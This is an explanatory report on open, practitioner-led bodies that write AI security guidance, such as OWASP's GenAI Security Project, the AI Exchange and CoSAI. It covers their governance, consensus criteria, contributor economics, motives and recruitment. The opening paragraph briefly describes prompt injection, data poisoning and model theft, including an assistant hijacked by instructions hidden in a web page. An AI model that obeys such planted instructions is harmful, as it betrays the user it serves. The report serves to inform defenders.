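# Open, practitioner-led standards bodies for AI security: how they recruit contributors and sustain adoption

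## What is an open, practitioner-led standards body for AI security?

AI security is the protection of AI systems against people who try to manipulate, corrupt or steal them. An attacker may hide an instruction in a web page so that an AI assistant reading the page obeys the attacker instead of its user (prompt injection). An attacker may also slip rigged examples into a model's training data (data poisoning), or copy a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and run it without the owner's consent (model theft). Much of the practical advice on these attacks comes from groups of security engineers, researchers and auditors who write it in public code repositories and chat channels, as volunteers or on their employers' time. They work outside the formal standards organisations, such as ISO and IEC, which governments or treaties recognise.

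A bank that buys a chatbot, the start-up that built it and the consultant who tests it need to use the same name for an attack to establish whether anyone has dealt with it. Few of them have the resources to research every attack alone. The *OP Charter* of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that dates from 2024, describes "a patchwork of guidelines and standards which are often inconsistent and siloed", although each new body founded to fix this problem also adds to the patchwork.

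The bodies define the scope of AI security slightly differently. CoSAI's charter excludes misinformation, hallucinations, bias and hateful content, as well as the use of models to write malware or phishing messages. The OWASP AI Exchange is a volunteer project that maintains one long public guide to AI threats and controls. Its *AI Exchange Charter* likewise limits the project to threats against AI systems. Its sister project, the OWASP GenAI Security Project, covers "security and safety risks" together, according to the *OWASP Gen AI Security Project Charter*.

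### Standard, specification, guidance

A standard is a document, agreed by a recognised process, that states requirements or practices for common and repeated use. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A specification is a text precise enough that one can check whether a product or organisation conforms to it. For example, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) prescribes the record a build system must keep of how it made a piece of software, and one can check whether a package comes with that record. CoSAI's founders wanted to extend those records to AI models. Guidance is advice, risk lists and good practice that nobody can formally conform to. The best-known example in AI security is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the most serious risks in software built on large language models. A company can act on the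 entry on prompt injection, but there is no test for compliance with the list.

These categories overlap, because "standard" describes how people agreed on a text and "specification" describes how exact the text is. ISO/IEC 42001 is both, since auditors certify companies against it. The official US definition of a standard is broader. *Revised Circular A-119* (2016), in which the US Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies how to use standards, counts even "guidelines" as standards if they are for common and repeated use.

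A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is a standard, because any group can use the word. *Identifying and tackling the risks of Gen AI systems and applications*, from the OWASP GenAI Security Project, lists an Agent Control Standard among the 2026 releases, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has an Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard. The leaders of the AI Exchange, however, wrote in their charter that the aim is "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards", by contributing their text to documents such as ISO/IEC 27090, the ISO and IEC text on AI security.

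### Three meanings of "open"

People use "open" for three different permissions: anyone may read the document, contribute to it, or vote on it. A body can grant one of these without granting the others.

These groups place the fewest restrictions on reading their documents. CoSAI publishes under a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution. The GenAI Security Project uses a Creative Commons licence that also requires anyone who adapts its work to share the result on the same terms. The AI Exchange waives all rights to its text, so anyone may copy it without attribution. Formal standards organisations, by contrast, commonly sell their documents.

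These bodies place few conditions on contributors. OASIS Open, a long-established standards consortium, hosts CoSAI under its *Open Project Rules* (2022). Under those rules, anyone may comment or report a fault, and anyone who signs a contributor licence agreement (which grants the body the rights it needs to publish the work) may propose changes to the text. The OWASP AI Exchange lets readers edit pages directly through its public repository, but asks people to apply before joining the closed channel where the regular authors talk.

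Voting is more restricted than participation. In CoSAI, the governing board approves official releases, and its votes belong to the sponsors, which are the organisations that pay dues, and one representative of the technical committee. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Project Governance* encourages every community member to speak in every vote, but only initiative leads, the core team and the board cast binding votes. CoSAI's *Making AI Systems Secure for All* offers technical participation "free and open to all developers", which covers two of the three permissions but not voting.

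### The tests of a consensus body

US law directs federal agencies to prefer standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" over writing their own. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) therefore had to define which bodies qualify, and its definition lists five attributes.

- **Openness:** interested parties get meaningful opportunities to take part, without discrimination and under transparent procedures.
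- **Balance:** a broad range of parties is involved, with "no single interest dominating the decision-making".
- **Due process:** the body publishes its policies, gives adequate notice of meetings, allows time to review drafts, lets participants see one another's objections and resolves conflicts fairly.
- **Appeals:** someone impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- **Consensus:** there is general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of objections.

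A standards body can charge for every copy of a standard and still count as open in this sense, because OMB treats price separately, as a question of whether the standard is "reasonably available".

The international counterpart is a set of principles that a World Trade Organization committee adopted in 2000. Weiss (2016), writing for the standards organisation ASTM, lists them as openness; transparency; impartiality and consensus; relevance and effectiveness; coherence; and the development dimension, which concerns the needs of poorer countries. The list has no separate principle for appeals, and it adds coherence, roughly the duty not to duplicate or contradict the work of other international bodies. Weiss concludes from the decision that the process used to develop a standard makes it international, whatever the body is called. On that reading, a volunteer group or a consortium could qualify,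 but only through its process.

Contreras (2019) points out in *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* that these criteria have no generally accepted definition and that organisations apply them differently. OMB also softened them. Its draft required opportunities to participate "at all stages", but it removed that phrase after commenters complained of the burden.

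These five attributes can still matter in court. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a body in a related field, writes rules for testing security products. NSS Labs, a testing firm, sued it under antitrust law. Contreras (2019) recounts in a separate article that AMTSO and its member Symantec relied on a 2004 law that shields standards organisations from the most severe kind of antitrust claim. In June 2019 the US Justice Department intervened to argue that the court should not dismiss such claims yet, because whether AMTSO met the law's definition of a standards organisation, which uses the same five attributes, was an open question of fact.

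CoSAI does well on procedure because OASIS requires public archives and fourteen days' notice to contributors before a vote on a release, and it hears appeals. CoSAI's balance is more doubtful. Of the fourteen founding sponsors named by OASIS Open (2024), twelve sell AI models, chips, cloud services or security products. The exceptions are PayPal and GenLab, a venture studio. Hospitals, public authorities and most other organisations affected by insecure AI had no sponsor's vote at the start. The technical committee reserves seats for academic, non-profit and government members, according to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*, but the committee is mainly advisory.

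The GenAI Security Project has the opposite profile. Participation is free and the rules favour consensus, but they do not require a balance of interests. The sitting board and core team elect the board, which makes the final decision in disputes and can rewrite the governance rules on its own. Contributors with a grievance can use the parent foundation's complaint procedures, but these are not quite an appeal on a technical decision. Both groups are open in the ordinary sense, but neither clearly passes all five tests. US federal agencies may still be able to use their standards, because OMB allows other standards where no suitable consensus standard exists.

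### What "practitioner-led" means

A standards body for AI security is practitioner-led when the people who decide the content of its documents build, attack, defend or audit AI systems for a living, and hold their positions as individuals rather than as representatives of an organization. The second condition is more useful for distinguishing these bodies from others, because engineers sit on every kind of standards committee.

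In a formal organisation such as ISO, an expert usually takes part through a national body, and the national delegation votes. In a consortium, a standards group that firms or individuals form under their own membership rules, the seat often belongs to a company. Under the OASIS rules, a seat on an open project's governing board belongs to the sponsor, which may transfer it from one employee to another, so an engineer who leaves Cisco for a rival loses Cisco's seat at CoSAI. OWASP's *Project Policy* (2021), which applies to both the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project, instead defines leadership as "personal, and not associated with any organization, company, or employer," so a project leader who changes jobs keeps the role.

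The difference is one of degree. CoSAI may appoint anyone as a maintainer, the editor who accepts or rejects proposed changes, whether or not that person works for a sponsor. Volunteers who act in their own names still have employers. The OWASP AI Exchange credits 83 people from 25 countries and lists employers for many of them, including Accenture, UBS, Trail of Bits, IBM and OpenAI. Its guidelines forbid advertising and require contributors to disclose any tie to a tool or article they cite, a sensible precaution because some contributors work for firms that sell AI security.

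### The main bodies

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that had long published a list of the ten worst risks in web applications. In May 2023 volunteers began a similar list for large language models. The project grew to include working groups on testing, governance and AI agents (systems that take actions with little supervision). By the time it changed its name in 2025, it had more than 600 contributing experts from over 18 countries, according to IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond ‘Top 10’*. In *Flagship status for two AI projects*, an email thread begun by Springett (2025), Starr Brown of OWASP reported a year-long plan to use both names to avoid losing market recognition. In 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced that its community had passed 30,000 members, but that figure counts members, not contributors as the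 600 does.

Companies started CoSAI. Google published its Secure AI Framework in 2023 and then spent about a year assembling a coalition, according to *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* by Venables, its security chief for cloud services. CoSAI launched on 18 July 2024 at the Aspen Security Forum. Its charter covers building, integrating, deploying and operating AI systems securely. In addition to the three attacks described above, the charter lists several that extract private information from a model or its training data.

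CoSAI started with three workstreams. One covered the software supply chain, including where a model and its components came from and whether anyone had tampered with them. Another was meant to help defenders decide what to invest in as attackers acquire AI. The third covered risk governance, including a taxonomy of risks and controls, a checklist and a scorecard. By July 2026, CoSAI had added a fourth on secure design patterns for agents.

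There is no official register of such bodies, but the membership list of MOSAIC, a coordination group, comes close. Several of the bodies formed MOSAIC in April 2026 at an invitation-only meeting in Arlington, described in SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026). CIS's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) lists the charter members, which include both OWASP projects, CoSAI and the Cloud Security Alliance, as well as NIST, the US government's standards institute, which is not volunteer-run. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation initiative with a working group on AI and machine learning, joined later in the year (OpenSSF, 2026).

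The table adds two newer efforts and follows the bodies' own sites in the second half of 2026. An asterisk marks a borderline case.

| Body | Founded | Host | Who may join | Who votes | Chief output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP GenAI Security Project | 2023 | OWASP Foundation | Anyone | Initiative leads, core team, board | Top 10 for LLM Applications |
| OWASP AI Exchange | 2022 | OWASP Foundation | Anyone may edit; authors apply | No vote in its charter; a leadership team of three steers | One continuous guide to AI threats and controls |
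| CoSAI | 2024 | OASIS Open | Anyone who signs the licence agreement | One representative per sponsor, one from the technical committee | Papers and tools from four workstreams |
| OpenSSF AI/ML security group | 2020 (OpenSSF) | Linux Foundation | Individuals and organisations | Governing board on budget; technical council oversees technical work | Guides for developers |
| Cloud Security Alliance AI Safety Working Group* | 2009 (alliance) | Cloud Security Alliance | Experts from industry, government, academia and civil society | No rule on the group's page; staff and co-chairs lead | Research papers and best practices |
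| Open Secure AI Alliance* | 2026 | Linux Foundation | Industry, researchers, governments | No rule on its home page | Open security tools; a proposal for sharing incident reports |
| SL5 Task Force* | 2025 | Institute for Security and Technology | Specialists, on contact with the team | No rule on its page | Draft standard for protecting frontier AI |

OpenSSF fully qualifies as an open, practitioner-led standards body because outsiders can do the technical work. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* (2026) invites individuals as well as organisations into the working groups. Under OpenSSF's *Organizational Structure Overview*, the technical council generally meets in public, though the governing board does not have to.

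The Cloud Security Alliance is a borderline case of a practitioner-led body. Two of its research analysts lead the working group alongside outside co-chairs, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Working Group*, so professional staff share the leadership work that volunteers do at OWASP. This may well help the group finish documents.

The Open Secure AI Alliance may not count as a standards body, partly because of what it produces. Nvidia launched it in July 2026 with a plan to build and share open tools (NVIDIA, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*) and handed it to the Linux Foundation about five weeks later (The Stack, *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*). The closest it has to a standards document is a request for comments on the Shared AI Findings Exchange, a proposed scheme for collecting reports of AI incidents and near misses in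 confidence and turning recurring failures into shared controls (Open Secure AI Alliance, *AI security has to be built in the open*). The alliance is only a few months old and has had little time to produce more.

The SL5 Task Force is the hardest to classify. It is named after the highest of five security levels that RAND Corporation researchers defined for AI developers, which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, about 50 people take part, in an executive track of decision-makers from AI companies, data centres and government and a technical track of engineers. The engineers are practitioners, and they are drafting what they call a standard. But newcomers have to write to the organisers, whereas newcomers to the AI Exchange can start editing immediately, and the intended users are a handful of American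 laboratories. Closed drafting may be the right choice for a document about protecting model weights from spies.

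## Why do practitioners and their employers contribute?

A bank can download the same copy of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications whether it lent the project five engineers or none. Economists call it free riding when someone uses a shared good without helping to pay for or produce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, free riding threatens the production of a good when each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, each member gives up more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution, and one member's choice has little effect on the rest. Open guidance on AI security seems to meet all three conditions. Free riding may also be unusually tempting here because an extra reader takes nothing away from anyone and so has little reason to feel guilty.

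### The free-rider problem in numbers

Suppose a standard for testing AI agents would save forty firms $50,000 each on their own research and on arguing with customers about test methods. Writing it takes 4,000 hours of expert time, which costs $400,000 at $100 an hour. Together the firms would save $2 million, five times the cost, but a firm that paid for the work alone would lose $350,000.

| Firms that split the cost | Cost to each | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each non-payer |
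|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400,000 | −$350,000 | $50,000 |
| 8 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| 20 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| 40 | $10,000 | $40,000 | (none left) |

Every firm would rather let others pay. If all forty had agreed to share the cost, a firm that dropped out would save $10,000 and add only $256 to each of the others' bills, so they would probably carry on without it. But if enough firms reason this way, nobody writes the standard.

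The temptation to let others pay is weaker in a small group. Suppose only nine firms are willing to pay, at about $44,400 each, for a net gain of about $5,600 each. If one leaves, the other eight only break even and may well give up. The firm that left would then get no standard either, so each of the nine has a selfish reason to stay.

A large enough user can also solve the problem alone. If one cloud provider expected to gain $500,000 from the standard, it could pay the whole cost and still be $100,000 better off, even if the other 39 firms paid nothing. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Google may have been in roughly this position with its Secure AI Framework. But the large firm pays only for what it needs. Suppose an extra chapter on small deployments costs $30,000 and is worth $10,000 to the cloud provider and $5,000 to each of the others. The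 provider will not pay for it, although the chapter would be worth $205,000 to the group.

Shared dues are another solution, but firms need a reason to pay them. The organisers could refuse to start until all forty firms had signed, so any firm that held out would lose $40,000. This threat is hard to believe, because the organisers would surely start with 39. Dues are easier to collect when they buy something non-payers cannot have, as at CoSAI, where sponsors hold nearly all the votes on the governing board.

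Olson's more general answer was to give participants private benefits, as a trade union does when it offers its members cheaper insurance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this his "by-product" theory. In the example, a firm spends $10,000 to lend an engineer for 100 hours. If the engineer returns with contacts and early knowledge worth $12,000 to the firm, it gains $2,000 whatever the other 39 firms do. The standard is then a by-product of 40 such decisions.

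It's less clear what happens as the pool of possible contributors grows. The economists Lerner and Tirole cite a model by Johnson in which adding potential developers doesn't necessarily make it more likely that anyone writes a program, because each has more reason to wait for someone else. But a text takes about as much work to write for 4,000 readers as for forty, and a larger group is more likely to include a few people who want it enough to write it. Open-source software does seem to depend on such people. The Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers* reports that 136 developers contributed more than 80% of the lines of code added to fifty leading packages. A security project with 30,000 members may likewise need only a few dozen very committed ones.

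### What individuals get in return

Lerner and Tirole (2000), in *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, treat skilled programmers' decision to give their work away as the sum of two payoffs. The immediate payoff is any salary plus the value of fixing a problem the programmer has, minus the burden of the time spent, which is lighter if the work is enjoyable. The delayed payoff consists of better job offers, easier access to investors and the respect of peers. They call these delayed rewards the "signalling incentive" because all of them depend on showing others how good the programmer is.

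They expect this incentive to be stronger when the right audience can see the work, when effort makes a large difference to the result, and when the result reveals a lot about the person's talent. Because they want an audience, programmers prefer to join projects that they expect other programmers to join, so expectations alone can make a project succeed or fail. This could help explain why an established name helps. For example, the same list of AI risks might attract hundreds of authors at OWASP and almost none on a personal website.

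Their evidence came from case studies of Apache, Perl and Sendmail, and they didn't attempt a statistical test. The Apache web server project used its website to credit everyone who helped, even people who only reported a fault, and companies such as IBM hired many of its contributors. Hann and colleagues later analysed contributions to three Apache projects between 1998 and 2002, and found contributors who rose through the Apache Software Foundation's merit-based ranks earned 13% to 27% more, depending on the rank. Some of that difference may reflect ability that employers would have noticed anyway.

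A security engineer could hope for similar rewards from writing about prompt injection, as well as conversations with people who have seen attacks that their employers have not published. However, the available surveys cover open-source software contributors, and there seems to be no comparable survey of volunteers in AI security.

### What contributors say about their motives

The Linux Foundation (2020) and Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science ran the largest recent survey. They invited contributors to the most widely used open-source projects and opened the survey to all other contributors. AIwire's *Open Source Survey Reviews Project Security and Sustainability Issues* (2020) reports 1,866 responses, but many people skipped questions, and only 577 answered the one on pay. More than 90% of respondents were men, and most lived in Europe or North America.

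The researchers asked each person to rank ten possible motives, shown in random order. The Linux Foundation's *FOSSコントリビューター 調査レポート (2020年度版)* (2021), the Japanese edition of the full report, gives the number of people who ranked each motive in their top three and the number who ranked it in their bottom three.

| Motive | In top three | In bottom three |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a feature or fix | 278 | 123 |
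| Enjoys learning | 276 | 62 |
| Creative, challenging or enjoyable work | 222 | 96 |
| Uses the software, so ought to contribute | 205 | 110 |
| Believes in the mission | 184 | 128 |
| Likes helping others | 154 | 117 |
| Receives pay for it | 99 | 326 |
| Likes working with peers | 89 | 133 |
| Hopes to advance a career | 83 | 252 |
| Values recognition from peers | 38 | 216 |

Career and recognition rank near the bottom of the stated motives, which seems to count against the signalling theory. But people may not like to admit to those motives, even to themselves, and many of the same respondents reported career benefits. According to the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Jobs Remain Secure During COVID-19 Pandemic and More Findings* (2020), 56% said that open-source work was important in getting their current job, and 55% thought it had improved their pay or prospects. The 56% includes people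 who chose "somewhat important", and about a third said open-source work had not mattered at all in getting their job. Neither result shows what would happen if the career benefits disappeared.

*The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) found career motives to be more common, because it let respondents agree with as many motives as they liked. It surveyed 242 contributors in June and July 2020, nearly half of whom arrived through a link on Twitter. Two-thirds agreed that they contributed to improve their career opportunities, 93% to improve their skills, and only 28% for pay. The two surveys are compatible because many contributors care about their careers but few put them first when forced to rank their motives.

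Gerosa and colleagues also asked people why they had started contributing and why they continued. From reasons for starting to reasons for continuing, the share who mentioned needing the software themselves fell from 29% to 22%, while fun rose from 9% to 19%, altruism from 18% to 27% and reputation from 4% to 11%. Compared with people who had three years' experience or less, those with at least fifteen years had over five times the odds of citing altruism, and likewise of citing pay. The less experienced group had ten times the odds of citing career. An AI security group might therefore attract junior people by improving their job prospects, and keep senior people because they like to help or because their employers pay them to. The evidence for change over time is weak because respondents had to remember why they started, often many years earlier, and people who had lost interest and left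 were unlikely to answer.

Security work was unpopular with the open-source contributors in the Linux Foundation and Harvard survey, who spent an average of 2.27% of their open-source time on it and wanted to spend hardly any more. One respondent described security as a soul-destroying chore that suited lawyers and people obsessed with process. The share is small, but its exact size is doubtful. According to a translator's note in the Japanese edition, the appendix gives 2.83%, and Cloutier (2021), in *FOSS Security, and Transparency at the Linux Foundation*, could not reproduce the published number from the data. Most of these contributors were software developers whose main interest lay elsewhere, whereas someone who joins an AI security project has chosen the subject. The survey is therefore better evidence of demand for security help than of willingness to join such a project. Developers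 asked outsiders for security fixes and free audits, which suggests that they would welcome security advice if others wrote it.

### What employers get in return

Most of the research on employers concerns telecommunications, where a standard can be very lucrative. *Social Capital for Hire?* (Dokko and Rosenkopf, 2010) notes that phone makers have paid Qualcomm billions of dollars in royalties since a 1993 wireless standard incorporated its patents. A firm can also gain without patents if the standard suits what it already knows how to make and its rivals have to catch up. This second benefit is more relevant to AI security. For example, a vendor whose product detects prompt injection has an interest in a risk list that puts prompt injection at the top.

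Dokko and Rosenkopf studied what happened when engineers on a US wireless standards committee changed jobs. Firms that hired well-connected engineers gained influence over the standards, because the engineers brought relationships that helped the firm learn what its rivals would support and strike informal deals outside the meetings. The gain was smaller when several people already linked the same two firms. Losing an engineer did not directly reduce a firm's influence, but it could when the firm had also changed its strategy. Engineers benefit too, because they can use a valuable network to bargain with their next employer.

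Firms also seem to join committees to meet other firms. Bar and Leiponen (2014), in *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting*, found that a firm's connections influenced which wireless committees it supported, and that firms were more likely to support a committee when its initiator worked on technology distant from their own. This fits a desire for new contacts and knowledge better than a desire merely to defend one's own products. Waguespack and Fleming (2009), in *Scanning the Commons?*, suggested that endorsement by an open standards community might improve a start-up's chance of being acquired or going public. Such endorsement could also give a young AI security company credibility with buyers when it has few customers to vouch for it.

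A firm may gain influence without a formal seat. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards and admits any interested individual, engineers from leading companies are more likely to become chairs. At 3GPP, which writes mobile-phone standards and where engineers openly represent member companies, working for a leading company has no significant effect on an engineer's chances of becoming a chair. OWASP's projects are more like the IETF, so its rule that people hold leadership roles as individuals may not stop large employers from gaining an advantage.

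Recruitment is a more mundane benefit. Four-fifths of respondents to the Linux Foundation and Harvard survey thought their open-source skills were valuable to their employer, although employees are not neutral judges of their own value. Employers have also become more permissive: 45% of respondents could contribute in their free time without asking permission, up from 36% ten years earlier.

### Do people write standards for the same reasons as code?

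The most common motive in the Linux Foundation and Harvard survey, needing a feature, is likely to be weaker for standards. A programmer can write a feature and use it the same evening, even if the project rejects it, but a security engineer's definition of "agent hijacking" is of little use until other people adopt it, which may take months or years. The motive probably doesn't disappear, because an engineer can use a draft checklist at work long before the official release.

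Contributors to a standard also find it harder to signal their skill than programmers do. Anyone can run a piece of code, see who wrote it and judge whether the problem was difficult, but a paragraph in a standard may have passed through a dozen reviewers, and there is no quick test of whether it works. Lerner and Tirole expected documentation to attract less effort than operating systems or programming languages because its readers are ordinary users instead of fellow programmers. They also mention the Perl Institute, which was meant to get dull jobs such as documentation done. It failed, though they suspect that personalities had more to do with the failure.

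Their reasoning does not fully apply to AI security, because people who hire security engineers read threat guides. The lead author of a well-known risk list probably sends employers a stronger signal than most programmers do, but a reviewer listed among dozens sends almost none. Public repositories make contributions visible by recording who proposed each change, and credit lists do the same for people whose work leaves no such record.

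Only one of these surveys compares coders and non-coders directly, and the sample is small. Gerosa and colleagues had 45 non-coders, meaning respondents for whom neither writing nor reviewing code was a main activity. The number of coders who cited fun rose from 15 as a reason to start to 43 as a reason to continue, while the number of non-coders stayed at three. The number of non-coders who cited altruism rose from eight to 15. The non-coders included advocates and evangelists, who are not much like standards authors, but the results suggest that a body that produces documents should rely less on the work being fun. Learning looks like a safer motive to rely on, since similar proportions of coders and non-coders mentioned it.

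Firms tend to send the same engineers to standards committees for years, and those engineers protect their employers' interests while trying to produce a standard that works. One of them told Dokko and Rosenkopf that a common line in private negotiations was "it's just what the company that pays my salary tells me to do". It would be useful to know how many OWASP volunteers feel this pressure, since they are supposed to be free of it.

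### Does pay drive volunteers away?

Some people worry that pay or corporate control weakens voluntary effort, an effect called crowding-out. A volunteer who sees a colleague paid for the same work may feel foolish for doing it for free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related "sucker effect", in which people hold back from a shared effort because they resent those who profit from it without contributing. Such resentment could easily arise in AI security, where consultants can sell services based on guidance that volunteers wrote.

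There is fairly direct evidence that corporate control puts people off. In the Linux Foundation and Harvard survey, 23% of respondents said they tended to avoid projects that required a contribution agreement with a company, while 10% said the same about agreements with a non-profit. CoSAI's contributors sign with OASIS, a non-profit, which probably loses it less goodwill than an agreement with Google would. TechRadar's *Corporate involvement in open-source projects might not always be a good thing* reports the survey's advice that companies move projects they back to a foundation with neutral governance. The survey measured stated preferences, however, and nobody checked how many contributors projects really lost because of such agreements.

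Pay looks less harmful to contributors' other motives. Just over half of respondents were paid for some of their open-source work, and most of those also contributed to other projects without pay. Nearly everyone who worked on open source during paid hours also did so in their free time. Even paid contributors ranked pay near the bottom of their motives. Gerosa and colleagues found that 43% of those who had started for pay later cited motives such as learning or reciprocity. This is the opposite of what we would expect if pay crowded out other motives, although only 27 people had started for pay.

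This evidence is inconclusive. Both samples omit people who stopped volunteering after a company took over, and three-quarters of the Linux Foundation and Harvard respondents had full-time jobs, so they had less reason to rank money high. A proper test would follow the same volunteers before and after a project began to pay some of them.

Until someone runs that test, it seems sensible to spend money first on work that few volunteers want. Contributors in the Linux Foundation and Harvard survey spent more time than they liked on maintenance and administration, and paid contributors did noticeably more administration than unpaid ones. A standards body has a lot of this work, such as merging comments, chasing reviewers and updating references. Paying an editor to do it would let volunteers spend more of their time on the technical debates they joined for.

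## How are contributors recruited and brought into the work?

An engineer who wants to contribute first has to find out where the debates happen. Open bodies mostly publish a way to join the work and wait for volunteers. Other bodies invite the people they want. The choice affects who writes the documents and how much bad text reviewers have to read.

### A newcomer's path through the GenAI project

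According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Becoming a Project Contributor*, new contributors should start with the charter, the governance rules and the terms on licensing and credit. The project encourages them to join OWASP but doesn't require it. They then check a roadmap, which the project updates every quarter, to see what each initiative is working on. An initiative is a working group with its own leaders and planned documents.

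New contributors then need accounts on the services the project uses. Most discussion happens on Slack, a chat service, and newcomers request access to OWASP's workspace through an invitation link or a separate form. If neither works, they can get help through a Google group. The Slack channels follow a common naming pattern, which makes the right one easy to find. Some of the writing happens in Google Docs and some on GitHub, where each initiative has had its own repository, although the project is consolidating them. Engineers will find these tools easy to use, but people without a technical background, such as a hospital's risk manager, might give up when they reach GitHub.

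The engineer then offers to help the initiative's leaders, who explain what they need. The project promises "No ceremony here". Newcomers may also "lurk and learn for a while", which is good advice because after a few weeks of reading they will see which gaps nobody is filling. However, some people keep waiting for an invitation and do not receive one.

A document typically takes four sprints, which are short, fixed periods of work, to draft, review and publish. Newcomers can join at any stage, whether to draft a section early on or to comment on other people's text later. The OWASP GenAI Security Project has "no selection process" for contributors, but it reserves the title of expert for specialists who have made significant contributions over time. An initiative's leader may also recruit by invitation, forming a review board of distinguished experts who have never contributed before.

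Contributors are rewarded with credit by name in the published document. The governance rules extend this credit to reviewers, but the instructions for newcomers limit it to "significant" contributors, so a reviewer who leaves three comments can't be sure of a mention. Credit is easy to give, and some people clearly value it. In *OWASP Agentic AI Security* (Beck, 2025), an application security architect announced contributions to several forthcoming documents on agents on a personal website. Beck also valued the feedback from more experienced colleagues.

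Contributors to the GenAI project don't have to sign a licence agreement, as they do at CoSAI. Anyone who adds text to a GenAI document automatically gives the project a permanent right to publish it under an open licence. This spares newcomers a step that might require a lawyer. But the project assumes that contributors own what they submit, which may not be true of an engineer who wrote the text at work.

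### Volunteer jobs and events

The OWASP GenAI Security Project advertises a few of its roles. Its *Volunteer Job Opportunities* lists two, one running the newsletter and social media and the other running events, and invites applicants to "build your career credentials". Each is a serious commitment for an unpaid post, taking five to ten hours a week, or at least 260 hours over a full year.

OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Newsletter & Social Media Marketing Lead (Volunteer)* calls for marketing skills, with familiarity with AI security optional, and offers experience, contacts and public thanks in return. Neither advertisement is for a technical author or an editor, probably because engineers seek out technical work that interests them, while few would volunteer to schedule LinkedIn posts. If so, the project is right to advertise the jobs its existing members are least likely to want.

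Technical recruitment is more informal. In January 2026, *OWASP Gen AI Security Project Newsletter* (2026) introduced an initiative on AI bills of materials, which are lists of the components in an AI system, and linked to the initiative's charter, repository, chat channel and open meeting. The project also holds open meetings, and about 400 people came to its first European summit on agent security in London in December 2025, though it's unclear how many of them later wrote anything.

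### Who takes part in the AI Exchange

The OWASP AI Exchange is open to edits from anyone but requires an application to join its authors' channel. This makes small contributions easier than in the GenAI project, but regular authorship harder. Newcomers can follow the community channel but not the authors' discussions. The application process lets the leaders look at a person's edits before admitting them.

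Of the 83 contributors on the public credit list in late November 2026, 65 gave a country. Of those, 27 were in the United States, 24 in Europe and 14 elsewhere. Germany had six, Britain four and India three. Nobody gave China, and Nigeria was the only African country listed.

About fifty people gave an affiliation, and no organisation appeared more than twice. They included staff of Capital One and BNP Paribas, several companies that sell AI security, and seven universities or research institutes. Only one person named a leading AI developer, OpenAI, and nobody named a regulator or a hospital. The list therefore shows little sign of capture by any one employer, but, like CoSAI's founding sponsors, it includes few people who represent organisations outside technology and finance that insecure AI could harm.

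Seventeen of the 83 people on the list helped review a security standard for the EU AI Act in the summer of 2026. Twelve of them have no other credit, so this one task, which lasted a few months, accounts for about one in seven of the people listed. Nine of the seventeen reviewers were in the United States, although the standard is European.

A review probably attracts people because they know exactly what to read and when they will be finished. Someone given a general invitation to improve a long guide has to find a gap first. Staff at a bank may also want to know early what the law will require of them. The credit list can't prove that the task itself brought these people in. Some may have followed the Exchange for years, and it's too early to know how many will return. Five of the seventeen have other credits, including Violeta Klein, who also worked on AI agents and on MOSAIC, the coordination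 group.

The total of 83 is also a rough count. People can edit their own entries, and one entry covers a whole team. Someone who fixed formatting counts as much as someone who wrote large parts of the section on attacks. The list includes everyone who has helped since 2022, even those who have stopped contributing, so it overstates how many people are active in any given month.

### Members, followers and authors

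The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced in a press release that it had 30,000 members, and explained further down that these are members on LinkedIn. In the same release, it credited the 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications to "hundreds of AI security experts" without giving an exact number. The nearest available figure is the project's total of about 600 contributing experts in 2025, which is 2% of 30,000.

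Even 600 may be too high. In May 2024 the project's wiki asked people who wanted to contribute to add themselves to a contributors page (OWASP, 2024). Such a list includes people who offered to help and never did.

A project's follower count is a poor guide to how much work it can do. If a document takes 1,000 hours of work and twenty authors each give four hours a week, they will finish in twelve and a half weeks. Gaining 10,000 LinkedIn followers who do no work on it would not change that. Five more authors would cut the time to ten weeks, assuming they need no training. The new followers would have the same effect only if one in 2,000 of them became an author, so the important figure is the rate at which followers become authors.

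Follower counts are more useful as a measure of reach. The new Top 10 had 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours, and a large audience surely helped.

Older bodies have the same gap between audience and participants. The IETF (2026) counted 50,000 unique email addresses across its mailing lists and meetings, and reported that 44% had never taken part in a meeting. The IETF also reported 1,224 on-site and 555 online participants at its July 2026 meeting in Vienna, a total equal to about 3.6% of the addresses. That percentage understates activity because much of the IETF's work happens by email and one person may have several addresses.

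CoSAI works in public repositories, so outsiders can see some signs of interest in each workstream. On GitHub, a star is a bookmark, and a fork is a personal copy of a repository, which people often make in order to propose changes. CoSAI had these totals in July 2026:

| Repository | Stars | Forks |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 54 | 10 |
| Preparing defenders | 63 | 36 |
| Risk governance | 34 | 5 |
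| Secure design for agents | 120 | 40 |
| Risk Map and tools | 92 | 35 |
| Administration | 90 | 11 |

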